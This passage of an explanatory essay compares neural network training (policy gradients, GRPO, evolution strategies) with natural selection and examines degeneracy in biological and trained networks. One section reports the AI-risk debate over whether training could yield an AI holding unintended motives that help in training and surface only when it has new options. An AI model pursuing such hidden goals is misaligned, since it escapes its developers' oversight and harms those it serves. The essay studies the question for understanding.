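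Real losses don't curve equally in every direction, and blind search takes less computation if only a few directions matter. In general, though, Otwinowski and LaMont find that the expected damage from a random mutation grows in proportion to the number of harmful directions. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017) gives this as a central reason why researchers rarely evolve large networks, since a random change to thousands or millions of weights will probably break what the network can already do. It proposes mutating each weight less if the network's outputs are more sensitive to it. This sensitivity is measured with the gradient of the outputs, not of the error, so the mutations are still not directed toward lower error.

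Ashby's example of the thousand wheels showed that blind search takes far longer if it keeps no partial successes. Following the gradient saves most of the remaining time, but only where there is a loss whose slope can be computed, and evolution has no way to do that calculation.

### The argument over evolution as a model for training

The question of whether training is like natural selection became a public dispute in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. One of their main arguments is based on a comparison with natural selection, which favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants but produced people who like sweet food and sex, not people who care above all about having descendants. Those desires used to lead to more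 descendants, but sucralose and contraceptives let people satisfy them without that result. The book concludes that an AI trained until its behaviour looks right may likewise end up wanting something nobody intended, and that this would become visible only when the AI had new options.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope had criticized earlier versions of this comparison in essays from 2022 and 2023. His main objection is that training a network corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, not to evolution. Evolution changed genes, and genes built a brain with certain rewards, but a person's wants formed through learning during that person's life. In his view, evolution corresponds to researchers trying out network designs and training methods. Pope also argued that selection could not have produced people who value genetic fitness as such, because none of our ancestors had the idea, so there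 was no variation in how much they valued it for selection to act on. The human writing used to train a language model, however, does contain the ideas its developers want it to care about.

Pope and Nora Belrose added in 2023 that gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, whereas evolution could never directly rewire a brain. An unwanted motive should therefore have trouble surviving, because training can put the circuits behind it to better use. However, the slope for a weight measures only how much that weight affects the loss on the examples in use. If a motive never changes what the network does on those examples, its slope is zero and the gradient doesn't change it. Many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which may wear away circuits that do nothing useful, but this doesn't correct a motive that helps in training and would do harm elsewhere.

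Pope is right that gradient descent on one network doesn't choose among individuals or have to wait for a useful variant to turn up. But Yudkowsky and Soares can concede this and keep much of their argument, which depends only on many different sets of motives producing the same behaviour in training. That is as true of instruction as of selection, and the pigeon trained on a yellow triangle raised the same problem. The remaining disagreement is about which of the possible motives training tends to produce. Human evolution is a single result from a different process, so it is weak evidence on that question in either direction. It does show that a strong and consistent pressure can produce minds that don't want what the pressure favoured.

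The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers, like breeders, decide what to encourage and can adjust as they go. He thought that people carefully bred for friendliness would quite plausibly be friendly across the range of behaviour we see in people now, though the method might break down at abilities far beyond ours. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959, breeders chose the tamest foxes in each generation and within decades had foxes that sought out human company. Some also had patchy coats and floppy ears, which the breeders had not selected for. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced many of the founders to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already valued unusual coats and some foxes were already friendly, so part of the outcome was already present in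 the founders.

Breeding resembles training in that someone sets the aim, but a breeder still works by comparing animals. Developers do the same with networks when they train several versions and release the one that tests best. A single training run is more like a lifetime of learning, as Pope maintains, though this comparison is less reassuring than he suggests. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who drew the same distinction in 2021, thinks that an AI that learned as a brain does would be dangerous by default, because people's wants depend on inborn rewards that nobody knows how to reproduce. It is also unsettled how far a brain's learning is selective, so the comparison does not settle whether training is selection.

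## Language models trained by sampling and reinforcement

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. To train a model to solve problems, developers have it answer each question several times, score the answers, and change the weights to make answers like the good ones more likely. Several complete answers therefore exist before any are scored, whereas gradient descent on fixed examples generates no alternatives before the error is computed.

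### Keeping the good answers, or weighting them

The simplest method discards a model's wrong answers and trains it on the correct ones. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on each question, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on it as on any other text. They then sampled new answers from the retrained model and repeated the cycle.

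A *policy gradient* can also learn from the wrong answers. For each answer y that the model gives, it changes the weights by

η × (R − b) × ∇ log p(y)

Here R is the answer's score, b is a baseline (usually close to the average score) and η is the learning rate. The last factor is the direction in which the weights have to move to make y more likely. The update makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and the baseline is 0, wrong answers don't change the weights, so the model is trained on the correct answers alone.

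Current variants differ mainly in how they set the baseline and how far they let the model move at once. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), from 2017, estimates the baseline with a second network. It also stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a fixed proportion, often 20 percent, since the model drew the answer. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), from 2024, has no second network. It draws a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer counts for 2.65 and each wrong one for −0.38. If seven are right, each right answer counts for only 0.38. If all eight are wrong, every answer counts for zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

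The eight answers form a population in a fairly strict sense. They exist at the same time and respond to the same question, and the credit each one gets depends on how the others did. B cells in a germinal centre compete for help in much the same way. Skinner's pigeon, by contrast, made its movements one at a time.

### From a softmax to the replicator equation

Suppose a model can give only three answers to "What is 17 × 24?" It gives 398 with probability 0.7, 418 with probability 0.2, and the correct answer, 408, with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for 408 and 0 for the other two answers.

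Language models compute their probabilities with a function called a softmax. In the simplified case each answer i has a number θ_i, its logit, and

p_i = e^(θ_i) / (sum of e^(θ_j) over all the answers)

If the logits change by small amounts dθ_i, the probabilities change by

dp_i = p_i × (dθ_i − average dθ)

where the average weights each answer by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore changes nothing.

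A training method has to choose the changes in the logits. The average reward is the sum of p_i R_i, and its slope with respect to θ_i is p_i (R_i − average R). An ordinary gradient step changes each logit in proportion to this slope. A *natural gradient* step limits how far the probabilities move, by the Fisher metric described earlier, instead of how far the logits move. For a softmax, this means finding the changes that satisfy

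p_i × (dθ_i − average dθ) = p_i × (R_i − average R)

and dθ_i = R_i is a solution. The left side is dp_i, so the natural gradient step gives the replicator equation.

In the example the average reward is 0.1. A replicator step of size 1 adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 to the probability of 408 and reduces the probability of each wrong answer by 10 percent of its value. An ordinary step of size 1 changes the logits of 398, 418 and 408 by −0.07, −0.02 and 0.09, and the softmax then converts the logits into the new probabilities.

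| Answer | Reward | Before | After a replicator step | After an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.681 |
| 418 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.205 |
| 408 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.114 |

The formulas are exact only for small steps, and a step of size 1 is large. Adding 1 to the logit of 408 and recomputing the softmax would raise its probability to 0.23, not the 0.19 that the formulas give.

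The replicator step is selection in Price's sense. The growth factor is 0.9 for each wrong answer and 1.9 for the correct one, 408, and its covariance with correctness is 0.09, which equals the whole rise in accuracy. The ordinary step raises the probability of 408 much less. It also makes the wrong answer 418 slightly more likely, because the logit of 398 falls much further. Under the replicator equation, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of their probabilities, which is 3.5 to 1 for 398 and 418. The ordinary step doesn't preserve this ratio, because it changes each logit in proportion to the answer's current probability.

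That extra factor slows learning most for rare answers. If 408 had a probability of 0.001 and 398 had the rest, a replicator step would nearly double the probability of 408, while an ordinary step would raise it by about 0.2 percent. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed this effect in matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails from then on. By the time the opponent switches, the learner has made tails very unlikely, and ordinary softmax training is slow to raise its probability again. A method that follows the replicator equation in discrete steps adapts much faster.

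The same factor also favors the more common of the best answers. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* contains a proof that, when two options share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead. Suppose two sound ways of solving a problem have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and everything else fails. One ordinary gradient step of size 1 raises their ratio from 3 to about 3.4, whereas the replicator equation would leave it unchanged. A model trained this way tends to settle on whichever good method it already used most.

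All these steps are averages over many draws, but real training draws only a few answers per question. Eight draws from the example model contain no 408 43 percent of the time. If the probability of 408 were 0.001, eight draws would contain none more than 99 percent of the time. An answer the model doesn't draw gets no score, and so no direct credit, however good it is.

### One set of weights for every answer

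In the example, each answer has its own logit. A real model computes every answer to every question from the same weights, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody has sampled or scored.

In an experiment from the same paper, researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions in two ways, each about half the time. When its answer began "I am Alice", it answered questions marked A correctly and refused questions marked B. When its answer began "I am Bob", it did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the mark. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to the questions marked A. The model's accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on those marked B fell from 0.40 to zero.

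The rewards favoured answers that began with Alice, and the model then began with Alice everywhere, even on questions marked B, where no answer had been penalized. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits near a useful one on the same chromosome. The researchers describe the result as selection among "policies", meaning whole ways of responding. That description fits well here because they had built two labelled policies into the model. An ordinary model has no such list, and it is much less clear how one would count its policies.

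Scoring selects some answers, but a gradient step then adjusts the weights. The change in the weights is therefore developmental rather than selective, as in ordinary training.

The step differs from the one in ordinary supervised training in its feedback. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning, call a score evaluative feedback and a correct answer instructive feedback. If a trainer shows the example model the answer 408, one step of size 1 raises the probability of 408 from 0.1 to about 0.32. The step would push towards 408 just as directly if the model was very unlikely to give that answer itself. A score of 0 for 398 contains no information about 408.

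### Whether reinforcement adds anything new

If training can only reward answers the model already gives, it may do no more than make the good ones more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by counting the problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. With one attempt, this measures the model's ordinary accuracy, but with hundreds it comes closer to measuring how many problems the model can solve at all.

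Researchers trained a model with seven billion weights on 2,000 competition-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 10.2 percent before this training and 28.3 percent afterward. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 69.1 percent before and 63.9 percent afterward. The longer they trained it, the better it did with one attempt and the worse it did with 256. The same reversal appeared in programming and in problems with diagrams. On the 30 problems of a 2024 school competition, the AIME, a base model solved 23 with enough attempts, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

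A model given many attempts at a problem can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rare successes. On a set of school word problems, they looked at the 25 hardest problems each model had solved and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 with the base model and 23 with the trained model. Their AIME checks covered only a handful of problems but gave similar results. The base model's successes over many attempts are therefore mostly not lucky guesses.

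They also compared these models with one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The model trained this way solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. One would expect this if training on scores selects among the answers a model already gives, while training on another model's text adds new ones.

On this evidence, reinforcement looks like subset selection and, as usual with subset selection, it uses up variation. But it is not obvious what counts as the stock being selected from. A softmax never gives any string of tokens probability exactly zero, so in principle the stock contains every possible answer from the start, including a proof of any provable theorem. It is more useful to ask which answers turn up in a practical number of draws.

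Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled the stock of methods directly. They taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic on eleven scrambled symbols. The model could work forwards, applying each operation in order, or backwards, starting from the result and undoing each operation. Which method works better depends on the problem. Before reinforcement, a model that had seen examples of both methods chose between them at random and solved 47.0 percent of a set of harder problems. After reinforcement, it matched the method to the problem and solved 95.7 percent. A model that had seen only the forward method went from 57.0 to 58.3 percent, and no new method appeared in any of the runs.

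Reinforcement improved how well the model carried out a method, as well as its choice between methods. A model that knew only the backward method had nothing to choose from, yet reinforcement raised its accuracy on the problems that suit this method from 38.9 to 96.0 percent. In the Price equation, with the methods as the items, the switch to the better-suited method belongs to the selection term and the better execution to the transmission term. Selection was mostly over after about 40 training steps, while execution took longer to improve. Better execution also depended on practising harder problems than those in the original examples. When the researchers used problems of the original difficulty, the backward model's accuracy fell to 25.6 percent.

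Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reported that reinforcement can produce new skills by combining old ones. They taught models the single functions f and g but not the combination f(g(x)), and found that the models could then learn the combination from rewards. The ability to combine also carried over to a different task on which the model had practised only the single skills. Training on the same data by predicting the next token had neither effect. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model learned longer chains of sub-problems only if its earlier training had included some chains of two.

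*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests why such results conflict. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Before reinforcement, the models failed all 150 test problems that combined the operations, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement, two of the models still solved none, but the third, Gemma 3 1B, solved 48 percent of the test problems on a single attempt, averaged over three runs. According to the training logs, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement. The other two models improved only after they had seen some worked combinations. With 100 of these, reinforcement raised one model's score from 6.4 to 45.2 percent on one attempt and from 18.0 to 48.2 percent on 64, so it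 also widened the range of problems the model could solve.

Selection explains only part of these results. As in any selective process, learning began only after a successful variant appeared. But a few lucky answers to six training problems led to correct answers on about half of a set of new problems that the model had never solved in 64 tries. Selection among the answers to one question cannot produce this improvement on other questions, but changes to shared weights can, because a change that makes one combination more likely may make others more likely too.

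Evidence is mixed on how far the gains from reinforcement extend beyond the kinds of problems used in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared reinforcement on ordinary problems with reinforcement on problems chained in pairs. On chains of three, which were not used in either kind of training, a model with four billion weights averaged 40.3 percent after training on ordinary problems and 69.4 percent after training on pairs. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could solve larger puzzles whose solutions had forms that did not appear in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed when a problem needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero in most of the tests that required a new strategy.

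Skinner's trainers could produce a response that had no chance of occurring at first by rewarding small steps toward it. A checking program that rewards only a correct final answer is more like a trainer who waits for the finished peck. Problems that get gradually harder, or that chain together skills the model already has, serve as shaping because each round samples answers from the model produced by the previous round. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small model trained for much longer than usual on varied tasks solved some problems that its base model never solved in any of the attempts sampled. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore apply only to short training on problems of one difficulty, though Yue's group doubted that current methods explore enough to get past it. None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion weights, so the results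 are weak evidence about longer training of the largest models.

### When the variants are whole networks

*Evolution strategies*, a family of methods that goes back to Rechenberg, vary the network itself rather than the answers sampled from it. Until recently few researchers expected them to work on large language models, because a random change to billions of weights seemed very unlikely to help.

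Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on models with up to eight billion weights. In each round they made 30 altered versions of the model by adding a small random number to every weight. Each version answered questions by always taking its most probable token, so that any difference in score came from the weights and not from lucky draws. They rescaled the 30 scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then moved the original weights θ as follows:

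θ(new) = θ(old) + α × average of (Z_n × ε_n)

Here ε_n is the random change that produced version n, before it was scaled down. Z_n is that version's rescaled score, and α is the learning rate. Suppose there are two versions and one weight, with random changes of +1 and −1, and the first version scores higher. The rescaled scores are then 1 and −1, so both products Z_nε_n are 1 and the weight moves up by α. The lower-scoring version contributes as much as the higher-scoring one, because the update moves the weight away from it.

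Because the rescaled scores average zero, the average of Z_n × ε_n equals the covariance between score and random change. The update is therefore the selection term of the Price equation, with whole networks as the items. If version n left offspring in proportion to 1 + (α/σ) × Z_n, where σ is the size of the random changes, the population's average weights would shift by the same amount as in the update. This requires α to be small enough that every version's fitness is positive.

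Qiu and colleagues compared the method with PPO and GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target number using a few given numbers. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

| Model (billions of weights) | Untrained | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
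| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Each reinforcement run used training settings found by a separate search, while all the evolution runs shared a single set, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour evolution, the researchers' own method. However, the comparison rests mainly on one puzzle.

The population is surprisingly small. Rechenberg's estimate implies billions of trials at this scale, and earlier evolution strategies had needed 10,000 or more versions per round for far smaller networks. A model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text may need changes in only a few directions, or may have many nearby directions that help, but the Countdown results don't distinguish between these explanations.

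Scoring a whole network also allows selection for properties that no single answer has. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train a model so that its reports of what it knows match what it can answer. This match is a relation between two outputs, and the paper describes it as hard to train by gradient descent on individual examples.

The 30 versions last for one round. The update merges them into one network, and the next 30 come from it. A strict Darwinian population would keep its members separate, as in the model in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026). The model is a crowd of tiny robots, each with its own settings. When two robots meet, the one with the higher reward is more likely to pass on its settings, which the other copies over its own. Occasional random changes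 keep the settings varied, and without that variety the crowd stops improving. Jung and colleagues relate the resulting change in the crowd to the replicator equation.

### How the five questions come out

| Question | Sampling and reinforcement | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| What is the population? | The answers drawn to one question | The altered networks in one round |
| Does variation come before feedback? | Yes | Yes |
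| Is it blind? | No; earlier training makes good answers more likely | Yes |
| Is there copying? | Marginal | Marginal; the versions merge into one parent |
| Does the cycle repeat on what it kept? | Yes | Yes |

Sampled answers are far from blind. The example model gives the correct product one time in ten, while a three-digit number chosen at random would be correct one time in 900. The model got this advantage from text written by people who could multiply, so the same arithmetic that decides which answer is correct also influenced which answers the model tries. That makes the variation directed in Kronfeldner's sense, as it was for Kekulé. The scoring is still selective, but much of the credit for a good answer belongs to the training that came before the reinforcement.

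It is harder to say whether copying occurs here than in the pigeon's case. A pigeon's pecks leave no record except in its nervous system, but a rewarded answer is a text, and the update raises the probability of that exact text, token by token. If a correct answer includes the words "let me check that again", the update makes this phrase more likely too, whether or not the checking helped. If a later answer adds another habit and is also rewarded, that habit becomes more likely as well. Differences between answers are therefore passed on. But no answer has a particular earlier answer as its parent, because the model blends everything it has learned into one set of weights and writes each answer afresh. By Godfrey-Smith's graded standard, the answers are a marginal Darwinian population.

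The claim that training "selected" a behaviour is much better founded for reinforcement than for ordinary gradient descent, as long as the behaviour appears in the sampled answers. The claim is weaker for whatever inside the model produced those answers, such as a motive, because developers score the answers and a gradient step then adjusts everything that contributed to them at once.

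## Degeneracy and redundancy as evidence of selection

A trained language model often keeps working when researchers switch off a part it was using, because other parts make up for the loss. Edelman thought any system that learns by selection must have spare abilities like this. He told an interviewer that a biological system has to have "degeneracy", his word for different structures that can do the same job. One could reason in the other direction that if trained networks are degenerate too, perhaps training selected what is in them.

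### Why a selective system needs several answers

A tailor who measures each customer can make one suit per person, but a shop that sells ready-made suits has to stock them before anyone walks in. It needs enough suits for nearly everyone to find one that fits tolerably, so most customers will find several.

Suppose a brain region has N neuronal groups, and each has a small chance p of responding well enough to a signal the animal has never met. On average, Np groups respond. The chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np). If an average of one group responds to each new signal, 37 percent of new signals get no response. To miss only 1 percent, the region needs an average of about 4.6 suitable groups per signal, however many groups it has in total. Alan Perelson and George Oster made a similar calculation for antibodies in 1979.

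The calculation assumes that the signal did not influence the groups before it arrived. A system that shapes its response to each signal can work with a single group. Edelman's argument therefore concerns the groups that exist before selection, not those that remain afterwards.

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Edelman and Gally argued that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. The standard example is the genetic code, in which six different three-letter sequences of DNA all code for the amino acid leucine. Redundancy, by contrast, means having several copies of the same part. Most people have four copies of the gene for haemoglobin's alpha chain, all of which make the same protein, and someone who lacks one copy is usually healthy.

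The difference between degeneracy and redundancy matters when conditions change. In 2013 Arvind Subramaniam, Tao Pan and Philippe Cluzel starved bacteria of single amino acids. The bacteria then made protein up to a hundred times faster from some synonymous codons than from others, although these codons had worked equally well in good conditions. Identical copies would all have slowed by the same amount.

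It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system has degeneracy or redundancy. Deleting a gene from yeast often does no visible harm. Zhenglong Gu, Wen-Hsiung Li and colleagues estimated in 2003 that a duplicate gene makes up for the loss in at least a quarter of these cases. In the others, unrelated genes may compensate, or the yeast may not need the gene in a laboratory.

### Six switches and a few lamps

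Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, turned both ideas into numbers. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It comes in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss is one bit. To find out what some elements contribute to a system's output, one injects random noise into those elements and calculates how much information they then share with the output. For a system of n elements,

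redundancy = (sum of the information each element shares with the output) − (information the whole system shares with it)

degeneracy = sum, over every group size k, of [average information shared by groups of k elements − (k/n) × information shared by the whole system]

Redundancy is high when many elements contribute the same information, while degeneracy is high when small groups of elements contribute more than their proportional share.

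Suppose the system is six switches and its output is the pattern of some lamps. Flipping a switch changes every lamp it is wired to from on to off, or from off to on, as with the two switches on a staircase. Flipping some switches at random while leaving the others alone produces a certain variety of lamp patterns, and the shared information is that variety in bits. Four ways of wiring the switches give these results:

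| Wiring | Average bits for groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 switches | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six lamps, one switch each | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One lamp, wired to all six switches | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Three lamps, two identical switches each | 1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.8, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Three lamps, three switches for one lamp each and three for a different pair each | 1, 2, 2.8, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4.3 |

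In the last row, the whole system shares 3 bits with the lamps, so the proportional shares are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Subtracting these from the averages and adding up the differences gives 4.3.

Tononi and colleagues found that degeneracy is low when elements act independently or all act alike, and high when their effects overlap but stay partly independent. The lamps fit this pattern. But the third wiring consists only of pairs of exact duplicates, and it scores 3.5, more than the single lamp. The measure depends on how the elements affect the output, not on how they are built, so a high score doesn't establish that the structures differ.

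Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, argue that researchers cannot distinguish degeneracy from redundancy by observing a system in a single context. They have to test it under conditions other than those in which its parts proved equivalent, and see whether the parts then behave differently. Paclet and Duprat also point out that the redundancy formula subtracts synergy, the information that appears only when elements act together, so redundancy and synergy can cancel out and give a score of zero.

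Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, applied the degeneracy measure to simulated networks of ten genes. Cutting connections seemed to raise degeneracy, apparently because isolated genes that never changed distorted the measure. When they made every gene flip occasionally at random, cutting connections lowered it. The measures are also impractical for large systems. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, point out that a system of 100 elements can be divided in two in more than 10³⁰ ways, and one version of the formula requires all of them. In trained networks, researchers usually remove parts and see what happens instead.

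### One rhythm from many crab circuits

A circuit of about a dozen neurons drives the steady three-phase contractions of the pylorus, the part of the stomach where crabs and lobsters filter food. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified model of this circuit, each with a different combination of cell properties and connection strengths. Roughly 450,000 produced a rhythm within the range recorded from lobsters, and the strength of a given connection could differ a hundredfold between two of these versions. According to the short review *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings from living animals confirm the finding, since the animals' rhythms match although their circuits differ.

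So there are many solutions, but the simulations didn't show whether they are equivalent. Marder's laboratory later ran the kind of test that Paclet and Duprat ask for, using another crab circuit, which drives the stomach's teeth. Two versions of this circuit behaved alike under normal conditions. They also behaved alike under one kind of disturbance but differently under another, which could not happen if they were copies.

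None of this requires selection within the crab's lifetime. In 2014 Timothy O'Leary, Marder and colleagues simulated neurons that make more or fewer ion channels, the pores that carry their electrical signals, depending on how much calcium is inside the cell. Calcium rises with activity, so its level indicates how far the cell is from its target activity. The simulated neurons reached similar activity with very different mixtures of channels. Natural selection presumably produced this way of regulating channels, but the differences between neurons arose as each one adjusted itself, without discarding alternatives.

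### Backup heads in language models

A modern language model is a *transformer*, which relies heavily on *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Researchers who study a model's internal workings look for *circuits*, sets of components that together produce some behaviour. They usually test a circuit by *ablation*, switching a component off and measuring how the output changes.

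In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A few "name mover" heads copy that name to the output. When the team switched these off, other heads copied it instead. The same year Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between the layers of a larger model and named it the *Hydra effect*. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showed that part of this self-repair comes from an operation that rescales the signal inside the model to a standard size. Removing one contribution therefore amplifies the others, even if none of them has changed what it does.

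More recently, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the backups directly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They report that GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" over "John" has a strength of 2.57, and that switching off the three main heads changes it by only 0.28. Switching off eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from adding up each head's individual effect. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless head while the main heads are working. Their method therefore measures each head's importance with the main heads on and again with them off, to find heads whose importance grows.

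This ranking put a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time. When the researchers switched off other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, slightly worse than chance. So the backups respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. The method also picked out more useful backups than random choice did in all eight other models they tried.

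Some apparent repair occurs without any other component taking over the lost work. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) presents evidence that certain heads in the undamaged model already oppose the answer that the main heads favour. Removing the main heads weakens this opposition, so the output falls less than expected. In the GPT-2 task, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule opposed the main heads' answer in this way.

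Both processes can occur at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads, one at a time, from a model with 410 million weights. As heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more and the opposition from other heads weakened, until almost none remained by the tenth removal. Only the backup heads are evidence of degeneracy, because an opposing head does not perform the function of the head it opposes.

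### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even in an undamaged network, more than one circuit may account for a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the researchers could examine every possible circuit. Within a single network, many different circuits computed the function perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations.

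It is less clear how far this holds for language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, changing the statistics of the test sentences but not the task led the search to different but interchangeable circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that the circuits it compared differed in function as well as structure. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that an ordinary study would present as the explanation of an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident.

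The last of these papers also found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with activity from other inputs, two standard ways of switching neurons off, gave completely different results for the same neurons. Some of the variety in published circuits therefore comes from the researchers' methods rather than the network.

Networks trained from different random starting weights also differ internally. Some of these differences are superficial, because reordering a network's units changes its weights but not what it computes, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. Wes Gurnee and colleagues allowed for this in 2024 when they compared five GPT-2 models trained from different starting weights, and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. In 2025 Ann Huang, Kanaka Rajan and colleagues trained thousands of small recurrent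 networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on four tasks. Networks that did a task equally well often had different weights and internal activity, and sometimes responded differently to unfamiliar inputs. Larger networks differed less from one another.

### What spare weights produce by themselves

So trained networks do have the degeneracy that Edelman expected of selective systems. But his argument does not show that a degenerate system was produced by selection. To infer that, one would need to know that other processes seldom produce degeneracy, and gradient descent produces it easily.

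Suppose a network has one weight for how yellow a shape is and another for how triangular it is, and adds the two results. Every training example is a yellow triangle that scores 2 on both inputs, and the desired output is 6. Any two weights that add up to 3 produce this output. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts. If they start at 1 and 0, they end at 2 and 1. If they start at 0.2 and 0.4, they end at 1.4 and 1.6.

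The two trained networks behave identically on yellow triangles. For a yellow circle, which scores 2 and 0, the first gives 4 and the second gives 2.8. This is degeneracy in the demanding sense, because different structures agree in training and diverge elsewhere. But training did not involve trying or rejecting alternatives for either network. It moved the sum of the weights to the required value and left their difference at its random initial value.

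Large networks have far more of this freedom. Yaim Cooper showed in 2018 that when a network has more weights than training examples, the weight settings that fit every example generally form a continuous surface with as many dimensions as there are surplus weights. In a network with 1,000 weights and 100 examples, each with a single number as its answer, the weights could typically change in 900 independent directions without increasing the loss. Physicists and mathematicians also call these flat directions "degeneracy", and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work from 2024 that connects them to redundant parts in networks.

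Dropout is another possible source of redundancy. It silences randomly chosen units at each training step, which penalizes a network for relying on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced GPT-2's backup heads. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in models trained without it.

Edelman and Gally's own position helps explain why the evidence is so weak. They held that degeneracy is both a condition for natural selection and an unavoidable result of it. One reason is that selection favours organisms for what they do, so it tolerates different ways of doing it. A loss function also depends only on the output, so it tolerates different ways of producing that output. Similarly, under Changeux's variability theorem, networks that have kept different synapses can behave in the same way.

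Finding no degeneracy would be more informative. If every new task had exactly one component that could do it, that would count against a theory in which training selects from a ready-made stock, because the earlier calculation implies that a stock with so few suitable components would often have none.

### Whether the alternatives came first

Edelman claims that the alternatives exist before the feedback, and this claim could distinguish selection from adjustment. Applied to a trained network, it implies that the main heads and their backups could already do their jobs, at least weakly, when their weights were random. A researcher could measure how much each head pushes the untrained model towards the right name, then see whether the heads that start with an advantage become the name movers and their backups. If they do, training may have amplified existing variants, as in the calculation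 with two pathways. If the starting tendencies don't predict which heads take on these roles, training built the heads' abilities.

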